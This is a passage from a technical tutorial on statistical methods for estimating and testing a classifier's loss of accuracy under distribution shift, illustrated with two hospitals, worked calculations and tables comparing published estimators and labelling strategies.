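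The problem remains under pure covariate shift. In Ben-David and colleagues' example with odd and even steps, any single cut-off that fits the source perfectly misclassifies nearly all of the target. Challengers that also use a single cut-off must make the same mistakes, so they almost never disagree with the classifier there. A more flexible family would include models that answer differently on the even steps, and these could disagree with the classifier on all of its mistakes. But they could disagree just as easily if the true labels on the even steps were reversed and the classifier were right.

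## Estimating the loss of accuracy without labels

A disagreement test can detect that something is unusual, but hospital B set its tolerance in percentage points and would prefer an estimate of the error. Several methods compute one from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Unlabelled inputs alone never determine the error, so every method adds an assumption about what stays the same. The methods can be judged against B's true error of 20% and its limit of 15%.

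### Reading the error from the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the probability of the class they choose is their confidence. The simplest estimate of the error rate is 1 minus the average confidence on the target sample. This is right if the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so users usually apply temperature scaling first, which divides the network's raw class scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source data. That constant may not suit the target, but on satellite images, Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the amount the estimate was off by, on average, from 33.5 percentage points to 12.8.

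Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), replaces the average with a count. The user finds the confidence level t at which

share of source inputs with confidence below t = error rate on the source,

and then takes

estimated target error = share of target inputs with confidence below t.

ATC needs the same threshold to work in both environments, but it doesn't need confidence to equal the chance of being right. A variant uses the entropy of the probabilities instead of the confidence. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

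| Target data | Average confidence | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 classes, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

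In the rows with new subgroups, the classes are the same but their members are of kinds missing from the training data, as if a class of dogs contained only unfamiliar breeds. ATC is still the better method there, but its typical error of 11 to 18 points is too large for a tolerance of 5. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one. In that model, ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the misleading feature's link to the label changes, but overestimates it if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target.

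Hospital B's shift makes both methods underestimate the error. Suppose that the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes and that the classifier is perfectly calibrated at A. Its confidence is below 68% on 10% of A's scans and on 17% of B's, so ATC estimates an error of 17% at B, which is above the limit. Average confidence gives 14.8% from the same scores, which is just inside the limit. Both estimates are too low because the classifier's probabilities still reflect a hospital where 20% of scans show disease, so a scan with a given score gets the same confidence at both hospitals.

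Recent comparisons show the same weakness when rare classes become common. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on 197 shifts in photographs and skin images. Networks trained on unbalanced data are overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, but temperature scaling applies the same correction to all classes. Fitting a separate correction for each predicted class instead lowered the average error of the temperature-scaled estimates from 7.3 to 7.1 points for average confidence, and from 4.5 to 2.9 for ATC. But when the target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, the average error was 27.0 points with the older methods and still 21.7 with class-specific corrections. These corrections assume that predictions of each class are right as often as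 before, which is false at B.

The problem also occurs outside imaging. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the predicted class frequencies than an estimator based on optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another with the least total movement. That estimator compares the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in the training data. Most of its errors were below 10 points, which is still not precise enough for a tolerance of 5 points.

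### Working back from the flag rate

If only the class frequencies have changed, the user can turn the earlier formula for the flag rate around:

disease prevalence = (flag rate − 5%) / (70% − 5%).

B's flag rate of 44% gives 39/65, or 60%. The error under label shift is then 20%, which is correct.

With more than two classes, the frequencies of the classifier's answers on the target equal its confusion matrix times the target's class frequencies, so inverting the matrix recovers the class frequencies. Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation, though they later learned that epidemiologists had used a version of it in 1966. The method works under the same conditions as their black box shift detection, even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated.

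A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes. With two classes, the formula divides any chance error in the flag rate by the gap between the flag rates for diseased and healthy scans, so a smaller gap magnifies the error. With 50 scans, the typical chance error of 7 points in B's flag rate becomes 11 points of prevalence. If the classifier flagged 40% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones, the same error would become 35 points.

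An approximate 95% interval for the error at B runs from 14.7% to 25.3%. This interval treats the classifier's error rates at A as exact. The same flag rate would imply an error of 16% if the true miss rate were 25%, and 24% if it were 35%. A reference sample of 2,000 scans contains about 400 diseased ones, which gives the miss rate a standard error of 2.3 points. Including this uncertainty widens the interval to 13.5% to 26.5%. With very small samples, the formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier flags none of ten scans, the estimated prevalence is −8%.

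The same correction helps when a language model judges whether other models' answers are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes simulations in which the true share of right answers was 50% in the test data and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the data used to measure the judge's mistakes. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased across this range, unlike estimators that assumed the share was the same in both data sets.

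Other versions use more of the classifier's output. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a soft confusion matrix, built from predicted probabilities instead of final answers. Another approach, expectation maximization (EM), alternates between estimating the class frequencies and updating each input's probabilities to match them, but it needs calibrated probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a method that needs only a weaker form of calibration. Its experiments used the largest target samples that each set of class frequencies allowed, so they provide little evidence about samples of 50.

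All of these methods fail if the appearance of the classes has changed. At the hospital whose scanner blurs its images, the flag rate is the same as at A. The formula therefore gives a prevalence of 20% and an error of 10%, when the true figures are 37% and 25%. More scans would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

### Reweighting labelled source data

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift instead. Every labelled source input gets a weight,

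w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x),

and the estimated error is the weighted average of the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example with two scanners, old scanners produce 20% of A's scans and 40% of the second hospital's. A's old-scanner scans therefore get a weight of 2 and the others 0.75. The classifier errs on 30% and 5% of them, so the estimate is 0.2 × 2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 5% = 15%, as it should be.

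Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, explains that the method needs source data wherever target data occur, and that very large weights can give the result a huge variance. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are of a kind that makes up 1% of A's. Among 2,000 labelled scans from A, about 20 are of this kind, each with a weight of 90. A common measure of the information left after weighting is

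effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is about 25 here. The estimate is as uncertain as one from 25 labelled scans, even though A has 2,000. Capping the weights at 5 reduces the variance but introduces bias, because the 20 scans then carry a third of the total weight instead of nine tenths.

The user also has to estimate the weights. Estimating two distributions of full images and dividing one by the other works badly, so it is more practical to weight on a few numbers, such as the classifier's score. Garg and colleagues weighted on confidence, and their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points on satellite images and 27.0 on images of living things from new subgroups.

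Weighting A's scans by flag status gives an estimate of 13.9% for B, the same as the earlier calculation under covariate shift. Weighting them by the full score gives 14.8%, which matches the estimate from average confidence. These last two methods seem independent, but they agree because, with a calibrated classifier, both assume that each score has the same error rate at B as at A.

### Changed patients or a faulty pipeline

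Importance weighting can also fail when the population is unchanged but the data about it are recorded incorrectly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, customers actually listen less. In another, a faulty join between two database tables replaces the activity figures of half the customers with zeros. Both lower the recorded activity, but only the first makes customers more likely to cancel.

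The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The optimal transport method here pairs current records with labelled past records and uses the past records' labels for the current ones.

| What happened | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
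| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held, but otherwise did worse than predicting no change in performance. When both changes occurred at once, neither method beat that prediction.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on labelled source data. The user checks the data pipeline's logs to find, for instance, what share of joins failed, and introduces the same fault into the same share of source records. The user then weights the source records to match the current population, using only features the fault has not affected, runs the model on the altered records and scores it against the known labels.

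They tested this on twelve public tabular data sets with simulated missing values. The estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On loan data, however, assuming no change was slightly better, at 2.9 points against 3.4. In a simulated twelve-week run of the cancellation model, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. In the main experiments, they also assumed that the user knew which fault had occurred. With four faults at once, the estimates improved as the user identified more of them.

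When a technical change is known, applying it to labelled source data can avoid the problem of a small target sample. Suppose hospital B's software compresses every scan before the classifier reads it. Hospital A can compress thousands of its own labelled scans in the same way and count the classifier's errors. Compression doesn't change anyone's diagnosis, so the labels stay valid. This measures only the effect of compression. Estimating the effect of any difference between the hospitals' patients still requires one of the other assumptions.

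### An upper bound from disagreement

An estimate that is right on average can be far too optimistic in a particular case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim instead for an upper bound on the error. Their method, DIS², trains another model to disagree with the classifier, as the Detectron does, but uses the disagreement to calculate this bound in percentage points.

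The starting point is an identity. The true labels disagree with the classifier on exactly the inputs it gets wrong, so the rise in error is the true labels' disagreement with the classifier on the target minus their disagreement with it on the source. Rosenfeld and Garg call such a difference a disagreement discrepancy. They train a critic to agree with the classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target, and assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. The bound is then

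R(target) ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √[(n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)].

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs held out from the critic's training, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails because of random sampling. The critic is a linear function of the classifier's internal features or of its raw class scores.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared the methods on 11 image datasets. The table leaves out classifiers trained to hide the differences between source and target.

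| Method | Average distance from the true error | Cases where the true error was no higher than the figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC with entropy | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% |
| DIS² on raw class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC was too optimistic in 70% of cases, by 8.4 points on average. Its overestimates of accuracy grew as the true error rose, so it was least reliable when the classifier performed worst. The criticism is somewhat more credible because Garg also led the work on ATC. Rosenfeld and Garg tried adding a safety allowance learned from other data sets, but the adjusted estimates still fell somewhat short of the intended reliability on new data sets.

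Their own assumption is no easier to check without labels, because apart from the sampling term it is equivalent to the bound. It is less plausible if the classifier's training penalized features that differ between source and target, since a critic then has few differences to exploit. For such classifiers, the bound held in only 75% of cases. The bound can also fail at the hospital with the blurred scans, for the same reason as the Detectron.

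With 50 target scans and unlimited source data, the sampling term alone is 17 points at δ = 0.05. Even if the critic found no extra disagreement, the bound would be 27%, so 50 scans cannot show that the error is below 15%. Reducing the sampling term to 5 points takes about 600 scans. At B, the best critic that uses only the score never flags a scan. It disagrees with the classifier on 44% of B's scans and 18% of A's, a discrepancy of 26 points, which makes the bound 10 + 26 + 17 = 53%. The bound is valid, since the true error is 20%, but it is too loose to help decide whether to adapt the classifier.

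### Turning an estimate into a test

A single estimate of the loss doesn't reflect the sample's size, so the user should compare an interval with the 15% limit. If the whole interval lies above 15%, the data support a finding of harm. If it lies below, they support a finding of safety, and if it contains 15%, they support neither finding. A one-sided test at the 5% level calls for a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side.

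The table shows typical results at B with 50 scans, treating everything about A as known.

| Method | Estimated error | 95% interval | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 14.8% | 11% to 19% | The chance of disease at a given score |
| ATC | 17% | 7% to 28% | The confidence threshold that matches the error |
| Label shift inversion | 20% | 15% to 25% | The appearance of each class |
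| Importance weighting on flags | 13.9% | 12% to 16% | The error rates of flagged and unflagged scans |

The true error of 20% lies outside the two narrowest intervals. An interval of this kind accounts only for random variation in the sample of B's scans. If an assumption behind the estimate is false, the interval can be centred on the wrong number and still look like strong evidence because it is narrow.

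Even under the correct assumption, testing for harm takes more data than testing for change. Under label shift, an error of 15% corresponds to a flag rate of 31%. To show that B's flag rate exceeds 31%, a test at the 5% level needs at least 22 flags among 50 scans, which gives it a power of 55% at B. The test for any change in the flag rate needed only 15 flags and had a power of 98.5%. With ten scans, the test for harm needs seven flags and has a power of 9%. It needs about 85 scans to reach a power of 80%.

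Suppose B's sample contains 22 flags. The lower end of the 90% interval for the error is then 15.6%, just high enough to raise an alarm. If the user also allows for the uncertainty in a miss rate measured on 2,000 reference scans, the lower end drops to 14.5%, which is too low to raise one. A simple way to include both uncertainties is to draw many new samples with replacement from A's labelled scans and from B's scans, and repeat the whole calculation each time.

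*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a reversed test, whose null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the tolerance. For each input, the filter computes a dozen numbers from the classifier's output, such as its confidence, its entropy and the gap between its two highest raw scores. A logistic regression, trained on held-out labelled source data, uses these numbers to predict the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. The filter averages this probability over another source sample and over the target sample, then compares the two averages using a t-test that allows for unequal variances. It returns "suitable" if it rejects the null hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise.

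In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a tolerance of zero, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy was more than 3 points lower than on the source, and did so over 80% of the time when accuracy was more than 3 points higher. Its error rate depends heavily on the inputs to the regression. On images from new years and regions, the full filter wrongly returned "suitable" for 1.8% of unsuitable cases, compared with 81% for a version that used only the spread of the raw scores. The target samples all had at least 666 images. Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift from the filter's scope.

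The 5% limit on wrong clearances holds only if the predicted chances of being correct are right on average in the target, or if the user knows how far off they are and adjusts the tolerance. A few labels from the target can be used to estimate this error. Pouget and colleagues found that the filter often overestimated accuracy on new images. The overestimate grew as accuracy dropped, but by less than the drop, so most wrong decisions involved small losses of accuracy.

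Much of this problem is hidden when the tolerance is zero, because the filter then errs only if it misses almost all of the fall in accuracy. With a larger tolerance, it can err just by underestimating the fall. Suppose hospital B used such a filter with correctness estimates that were perfectly calibrated at hospital A. The estimated fall in accuracy would be 4.8 points, but the true fall would be 10. With a tolerance of 5 points, the filter would wrongly clear the classifier about 5% of the time with 50 scans. With a tolerance of 8 points, the shift would still be harmful, but the filter would clear the classifier about 40% of the time with 50 scans and almost always with 666.

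## What a few labels add

If radiologists label a random sample of hospital B's scans, the share that the classifier gets wrong estimates its error at B under any kind of shift, including shifts that unlabelled scans cannot reveal. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a case where the inputs keep their distribution but random noise corrupts the target labels. If a hospital's records reversed the diagnosis of a random 10% of patients, a classifier with a 10% error rate would disagree with 18% of the records.

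Labeling mistakes make the count less accurate. If the radiologists mislabel a random 5% of scans, a true error rate of 20% appears as 23%, and one of 10% as 14%. The calculations below assume that the labels are correct and that B draws the scans at random, one per patient.

### An exact test of the error rate

B's tolerance sets a limit of 15%, so the null hypothesis of no harm is that the error is at most 15%. With 20 labels and an error of exactly 15%, the chance of at least m mistakes is

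Σ C(20, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(20−k), summed over k = m to 20.

This probability is 6.7% for six mistakes and 2.2% for seven, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis at seven or more mistakes. If B's true error is 20%, the test rejects it only 9% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes and error rates.

| Labels | Mistakes needed for an alarm | False alarm probability at 15% error | Power at 20% error | Power at 30% error | Power at 40% error |
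|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5.0% | 12% | 35% | 62% |
| 20 | 7 | 2.2% | 9% | 39% | 75% |
| 50 | 13 | 3.0% | 19% | 78% | 99% |
| 100 | 22 | 3.9% | 35% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The test detects an error of 20% slightly more often with ten labels than with 20, because mistakes come in whole numbers and the test with ten labels happens to use its full 5% allowance. With 20 labels, the test will usually catch a classifier that has become very bad, but not one whose error has doubled from 10% to 20%. To detect that doubling with 80% power, B needs about 340 labels by the normal approximation, and slightly more for the exact test.

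The most likely result at B is four mistakes in 20. The exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate then runs from 6% to 44%, so the classifier could be doing better than at hospital A or far worse.

### What the label shift assumption is worth

Under label shift, the test for harm based on B's flag rate reaches 80% power with about 85 unlabelled scans, while a direct count needs about 340 labelled ones. The flag-rate test needs fewer scans because most of its information comes from the label shift assumption, which fixes the miss rate at 30% and the false flag rate at 5%. Only the disease prevalence is left to estimate, and a mistake of 4 points in the prevalence changes the estimated error by only 1 point. With 50 unlabelled scans, the estimated error has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2.7 points. A direct count needs about 220 labels to be as precise.

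If the assumption is false, this precision doesn't help. At the hospital with the blurred scans, the error rate estimated from the flag rate is 10%, but the true rate is 25%. Labeling randomly chosen scans gives the right error rate on average. With 20 labels, the test detects the problem only 21% of the time, but about 90 labels raise this to 80%.

A few labels can also test the label shift assumption. If 7 of the 20 labelled scans at that hospital show disease, the classifier should miss about two of them under label shift. Five or more misses would be significant at the 5% level, and at the true miss rate of 60%, this happens 42% of the time. This test has twice the power of the direct test for harm because it uses the rate that has changed most. It would not detect a change in the false flag rate, so a pass does not confirm label shift.

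If B trusts the assumption, it can use its labels to count diseased scans instead of mistakes. Twenty labels give the prevalence a standard error of 11 points, about the same as the estimate from the flags on all 50 scans, so labels are not obviously better for measuring a pure label shift. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), which gives deployment across hospital sites as an example of label shift, recommends unlabelled methods such as black box shift estimation for measuring its size.

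### Safe until shown harmful, or harmful until shown safe

The test above treats the classifier as safe until the labels show that it is harmful. B can reverse this by making the null hypothesis that the error is 15% or more, and rejecting it only if the classifier makes so few mistakes that an error of 15% would rarely produce them. If the error is 15%, the chance that the classifier makes no mistakes on n labelled examples is 0.85^n, which is 5.4% for 18 examples and 4.6% for 19. B therefore needs at least 19 labels to show at the 5% level that the error is below 15%, and the classifier must get all 19 right. Allowing one mistake raises the minimum to 30 labels, and allowing two raises it to 40.

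With 20 labels, the two tests lead to these decisions:

| Mistakes in 20 labels | Safe until shown harmful | Harmful until shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep using the classifier | Use the classifier |
| 1 to 6 | Keep using the classifier | Do not use it yet |
| 7 or more | Stop | Do not use it |

At B's error of 20%, the count falls in the middle row 90% of the time. If the error were still 10%, meaning that nothing had got worse, it would fall there 88% of the time. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on which hypothesis B chose as its null, and hardly at all on the labels. Even a classifier whose error is still 10% has only a 12% chance of classifying all 20 scans correctly. With about 280 labels, such a classifier would have an 80% chance of passing the reversed test.

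For B, "harmful until shown safe" seems the better default. B has not started using the classifier and its radiologists already read the scans, so waiting would do little harm compared with missing disease in 18 of every 100 patients. A hospital that has relied on the classifier for years and can't replace it quickly might reasonably choose the other default. Either hospital should choose its default before it sees the labels, and report one to six mistakes as undecided. The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues returns "inconclusive" for such results, which describes the evidence better than "unsafe".

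The number of labels also has to be fixed in advance. A hospital that finds one mistake in 20 and then labels ten more in the hope of passing has given itself two chances, so the false clearance probability it calculated no longer applies. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a method for labels that arrive over time.

Prediction sets need a similar minimum. Han and colleagues propose a labelled audit that sets a separate threshold for each class, and calculate how many labels it needs before it can exclude that class from any set:

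labels per class ≥ log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α).

K is the number of classes, α is the share of true labels that the sets may omit, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With two classes, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the audit needs 42 diseased scans and 42 healthy ones. Healthy scans are scarcer at B, so collecting 42 of them by random sampling takes about 105 labels. With only 20 labels, the audit would put both classes in every set.

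### Choosing which scans to label

A random sample spends many labels on scans that the classifier almost certainly got right. Stratified sampling divides the scans into groups, called strata, and fixes how many to label in each. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) forms the groups from the classifier's outputs alone, which costs nothing extra. If W_h is the share of all scans in group h, e_h the error rate there and n_h the number of labels, then

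estimated error = Σ W_h × (share of mistakes among the labelled scans of group h),

variance = Σ W_h² × e_h × (1 − e_h) / n_h.

This variance is calculated as if the group shares were known exactly. B estimates them from only 50 scans, and the figures below include the small uncertainty this adds.

At B, 44% of scans are flagged and have an error rate of 4.5%, while the other 56% have an error rate of 32%. Proportional allocation divides the labels according to group size, so 9 go to flagged scans and 11 to unflagged ones. Neyman allocation gives more labels to groups where the outcome varies more, so 5 go to flagged scans and 15 to unflagged ones.

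But B can't calculate the Neyman allocation without knowing the error rates it is trying to measure. If it uses the rates from hospital A, where the classifier is wrong more often on flagged scans than on unflagged ones, it will label 11 flagged scans and 9 unflagged ones. The table shows that this is worse than choosing scans at random.

| How B uses its labels | Standard error of the estimated error |
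|---|---|
| 20 random scans | 8.9 points |
| 9 flagged, 11 unflagged (proportional) | 8.7 points |
| 5 flagged, 15 unflagged (best for B) | 8.1 points |
| 11 flagged, 9 unflagged (best if A's error rates held) | 9.3 points |
| All 50 scans | 5.7 points |

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found the same danger in real data. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, on 34 tasks, and grouped the images by how likely a model was to be right about them. On handwritten digits, the best design cut the mean squared error by 89% compared with random sampling, so it needed about a ninth as many labels. On images of lymph node tissue and of retinas, proportional allocation cut the error by at most 3%. The savings depend on how well the model's confidence separates right answers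 from wrong ones, and it barely separated them for these medical images.

Fogliato and colleagues also trained classifiers on two collections with known shifts. The gains over random sampling tended to be smaller on the shifted data. Neyman allocation often did worse than random sampling on photographs of wild animals from new locations, and they advise caution with it when the test data may differ from the training data, as they may at B. Proportional allocation is safer because it is never noticeably worse than random sampling, even if its gain at B is tiny.

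Active testing goes further and picks scans one at a time. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, draw each next input at random, but give a higher probability to inputs on which they expect a larger loss. On its own this would overestimate the error, so they give each labelled input a weight. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N inputs, drawn with probability q, the weight is

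v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1],

and the estimated risk is the average of weight times loss. Suppose B plans 20 labels from its 50 scans. If the first scan had the ordinary 1 in 50 chance of selection, its weight is 1. If it had twice that chance, its weight is 0.69, and if it had half, 1.61. The weights make the estimate right on average for the pool, as long as every remaining scan has some chance of selection.

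With full-sized training sets, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels with active testing as with random sampling on the simpler image collections, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a harder one. They got these gains by using an ensemble of other networks to predict the losses. When they instead used the tested classifier's own uncertainty, active testing was less precise than random sampling for an ordinary network trained on only 250 images. If a network is confident in its mistakes, this method is less likely to select them for labeling. A shift would tend to make such mistakes more common, but their main experiments don't include one.

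None of these designs can remove the chance error in the 50 scans themselves, which leaves a standard error of 5.7 points even if all 50 are labelled. The exact binomial test also needs a simple random sample, so stratified and active sampling require approximate intervals, which are less trustworthy with 20 labels. A random sample is easy to reuse, too. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) points out that one label can be used to evaluate every candidate classifier on the same input. B could therefore use the same labels later to help choose among adapted models.

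### When the available labels are not random

A hospital often has some labels already, but not for a random set of patients. Doctors order further tests mainly for patients who look ill, so flagged scans are more likely to get a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose B has diagnoses for half of its flagged scans and a tenth of its unflagged ones. Then, on average, every 100 scans include 22 labelled flagged scans, with 1 mistake, and 5.6 labelled unflagged scans, with 1.8 mistakes. The error rate among labelled scans is about 10%, the same as at A, although B's true error rate is 20%.

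Weighting each labelled scan by the inverse of its chance of getting a label corrects this. Flagged scans get a weight of 2 and unflagged ones a weight of 10, which gives 1 × 2 + 1.8 × 10 = 20 mistakes per 100 scans. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, set out the conditions for this: every kind of input must have some chance of a label, and among inputs that look alike, that chance must not depend on the true class. The second condition fails if doctors also act on symptoms that the scan does not show. A random sample of 20 scans avoids the problem and may be more useful than a larger set of diagnoses that B happens to have.

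### Correcting a prediction with labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a few labels with predictions for all the inputs. Let z be 1 if the classifier is wrong about a scan and 0 if it is right, and let g be a prediction of z, such as 1 minus the classifier's confidence. The estimate is

estimated error = average z on labelled scans + λ × (average g on all scans − average g on labelled scans).

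The second term corrects for luck in the choice of labelled scans. Suppose the classifier makes 4 mistakes on B's 20 labelled scans, an error of 20%. Its confidence predicts an error of 14.8% on all 50 scans but only 13% on the 20 labelled ones, so these were slightly easier than average. With λ = 1, the estimate rises to 20% + 1.8% = 21.8%. Equivalently, it is the confidence-based estimate of 14.8% plus the 7 percentage points by which confidence understated the error on the labelled scans.

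The predictions can be badly wrong without spoiling the average result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimator remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. This makes it very different from the label-free methods, which pass any bias in their predictions straight on to the estimate. But bad predictions do reduce the precision. With the best λ, the variance for n labels out of N scans in total follows from a result of Zou and colleagues:

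variance = (variance of z / n) × [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between z and g. If B's scores follow the same bell curves as before, ρ is about 0.29. The factor in square brackets is then 1 − 0.29² × 0.6 = 0.95, and the standard error falls from 8.9 to 8.7 points. B's 20 labels do the work of 21. With an unlimited supply of unlabelled scans they would do the work of 22, so the main obstacle is the weak predictions.

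A prediction from A's records can even increase the standard error at B. The classifier is wrong more often on flagged scans than on unflagged ones at A, but less often at B. If g is A's error rate for flagged or unflagged scans and λ is 1, the standard error at B rises to 9.4 points. The best λ would be negative, but the 20 labels from B are the only way to find that out.

PPI++, a popular version of the method, estimates λ from the labels. In large samples it is never worse than a plain average of the labels, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can be worse in small ones, because errors in λ add variance. For data that follow bell curves, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. If the user splits the labels in half and estimates λ for each half from the other, the correlation must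 exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35. B's correlation of 0.29 falls between the two. Right-or-wrong outcomes do not follow bell curves, so these limits are only a rough guide, but they suggest that B has almost nothing to gain.

If the labels aren't split, the usual PPI++ intervals are always narrower than those from labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, Mani and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions were good (a correlation of 0.81). Splitting the labels gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often.

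Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than a plain average when labels are scarce. They note that earlier studies had used at least 50 labels and usually more than 200. Their remedy is to shrink the estimated λ towards zero by adding a constant to the denominator of its formula, which limits the error caused by an estimate that is far off. A simpler option for B is to fix λ before labelling. With λ = 1 and the classifier's confidence as the prediction, the standard error is still 8.7 points.

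The method is more useful to a hospital with several hundred labels and a good independent predictor of mistakes, such as a second, stronger model. Zou and colleagues extend it to the rates at which a classifier flags diseased and healthy cases. These rates matter more than the overall error to a hospital whose main concern is missed disease. But B's 20 labels would include only about 12 diseased scans, so the miss rate would have a standard error of about 13 points before any correction.

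### Labelling the most target-like inputs

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a different way to use a few labels after a two-sample test has detected a shift. The user trains a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then has an expert label the target inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as target. If the deployed classifier does badly on these inputs, the user treats the shift as harmful. In their experiments on small images, this separated harmful shifts from benign ones, and they report that it took far fewer labels than labeling the full sample would.

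The check measures the error on the inputs that look most unlike the source, which can differ greatly from the error on the whole target. Suppose a new scanner produces 10% of a hospital's scans, and the classifier misclassifies half of these but only 10% of the rest. The overall error is 14%, within the limit, but a check that labels only the new scanner's scans will measure an error of about 50%.

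The check can also miss harm. Suppose B trains a domain classifier on 25 of its scans and labels the ten most target-like of the other 25. The only real difference between the hospitals is that B has more disease, so the most target-like scans are those that look most clearly diseased. If the domain classifier judges disease from the deployed classifier's score, it will pick scans with very high scores. The deployed classifier is wrong about only 4% of these, compared with 20% of all B's scans, so B would conclude that the shift is benign. If the domain classifier instead recognises disease perfectly from the image, it will pick only diseased scans, and the deployed classifier misses 30% of these, which overstates its error at B.

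A domain classifier trained on 25 scans from B might rank the others almost at random. The check would then amount to a binomial test on ten random scans, which has low power.

Labelling the most target-like scans is still a good way to find out what is new at B and whether the classifier works on it. To estimate the overall error as well, B could make these scans more likely to be selected, without excluding the others, and apply the weights from active testing.

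## Repeating the test without piling up false alarms

A hospital that uses a classifier keeps receiving new scans, so it will want to test more than once. Suppose B uses the classifier, and each week its radiologists label 20 random scans and test those labels at the 5% level. If the weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

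Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of only the latest 20, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For normally distributed data, a two-sided 5% test repeated after each of 50 equal batches has about a 32% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is certain.

B could apply the Bonferroni correction and run each weekly test at a level of 5%/52, or about 0.1%. An alarm would then require ten mistakes in 20 labels instead of seven, and the chance of detecting an error rate of 40% in any one week would fall from 75% to 24%. If the monitoring has no end date, there is no number to divide by, so the levels must keep shrinking over time. One scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider gives the i-th test a level of 6α/(π²i²), which for α = 5% is about 0.001% by week 52. They found that such corrections lose a lot of power when each test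 reuses the earlier data. Successive tests then tend to raise false alarms together, but Bonferroni counts each one separately.

### Intervals that hold at every look

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size t, that has a 95% chance of being right at every sample size at once:

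P(the interval at time t contains the true value, for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The user can therefore look after every label and stop whenever they like.

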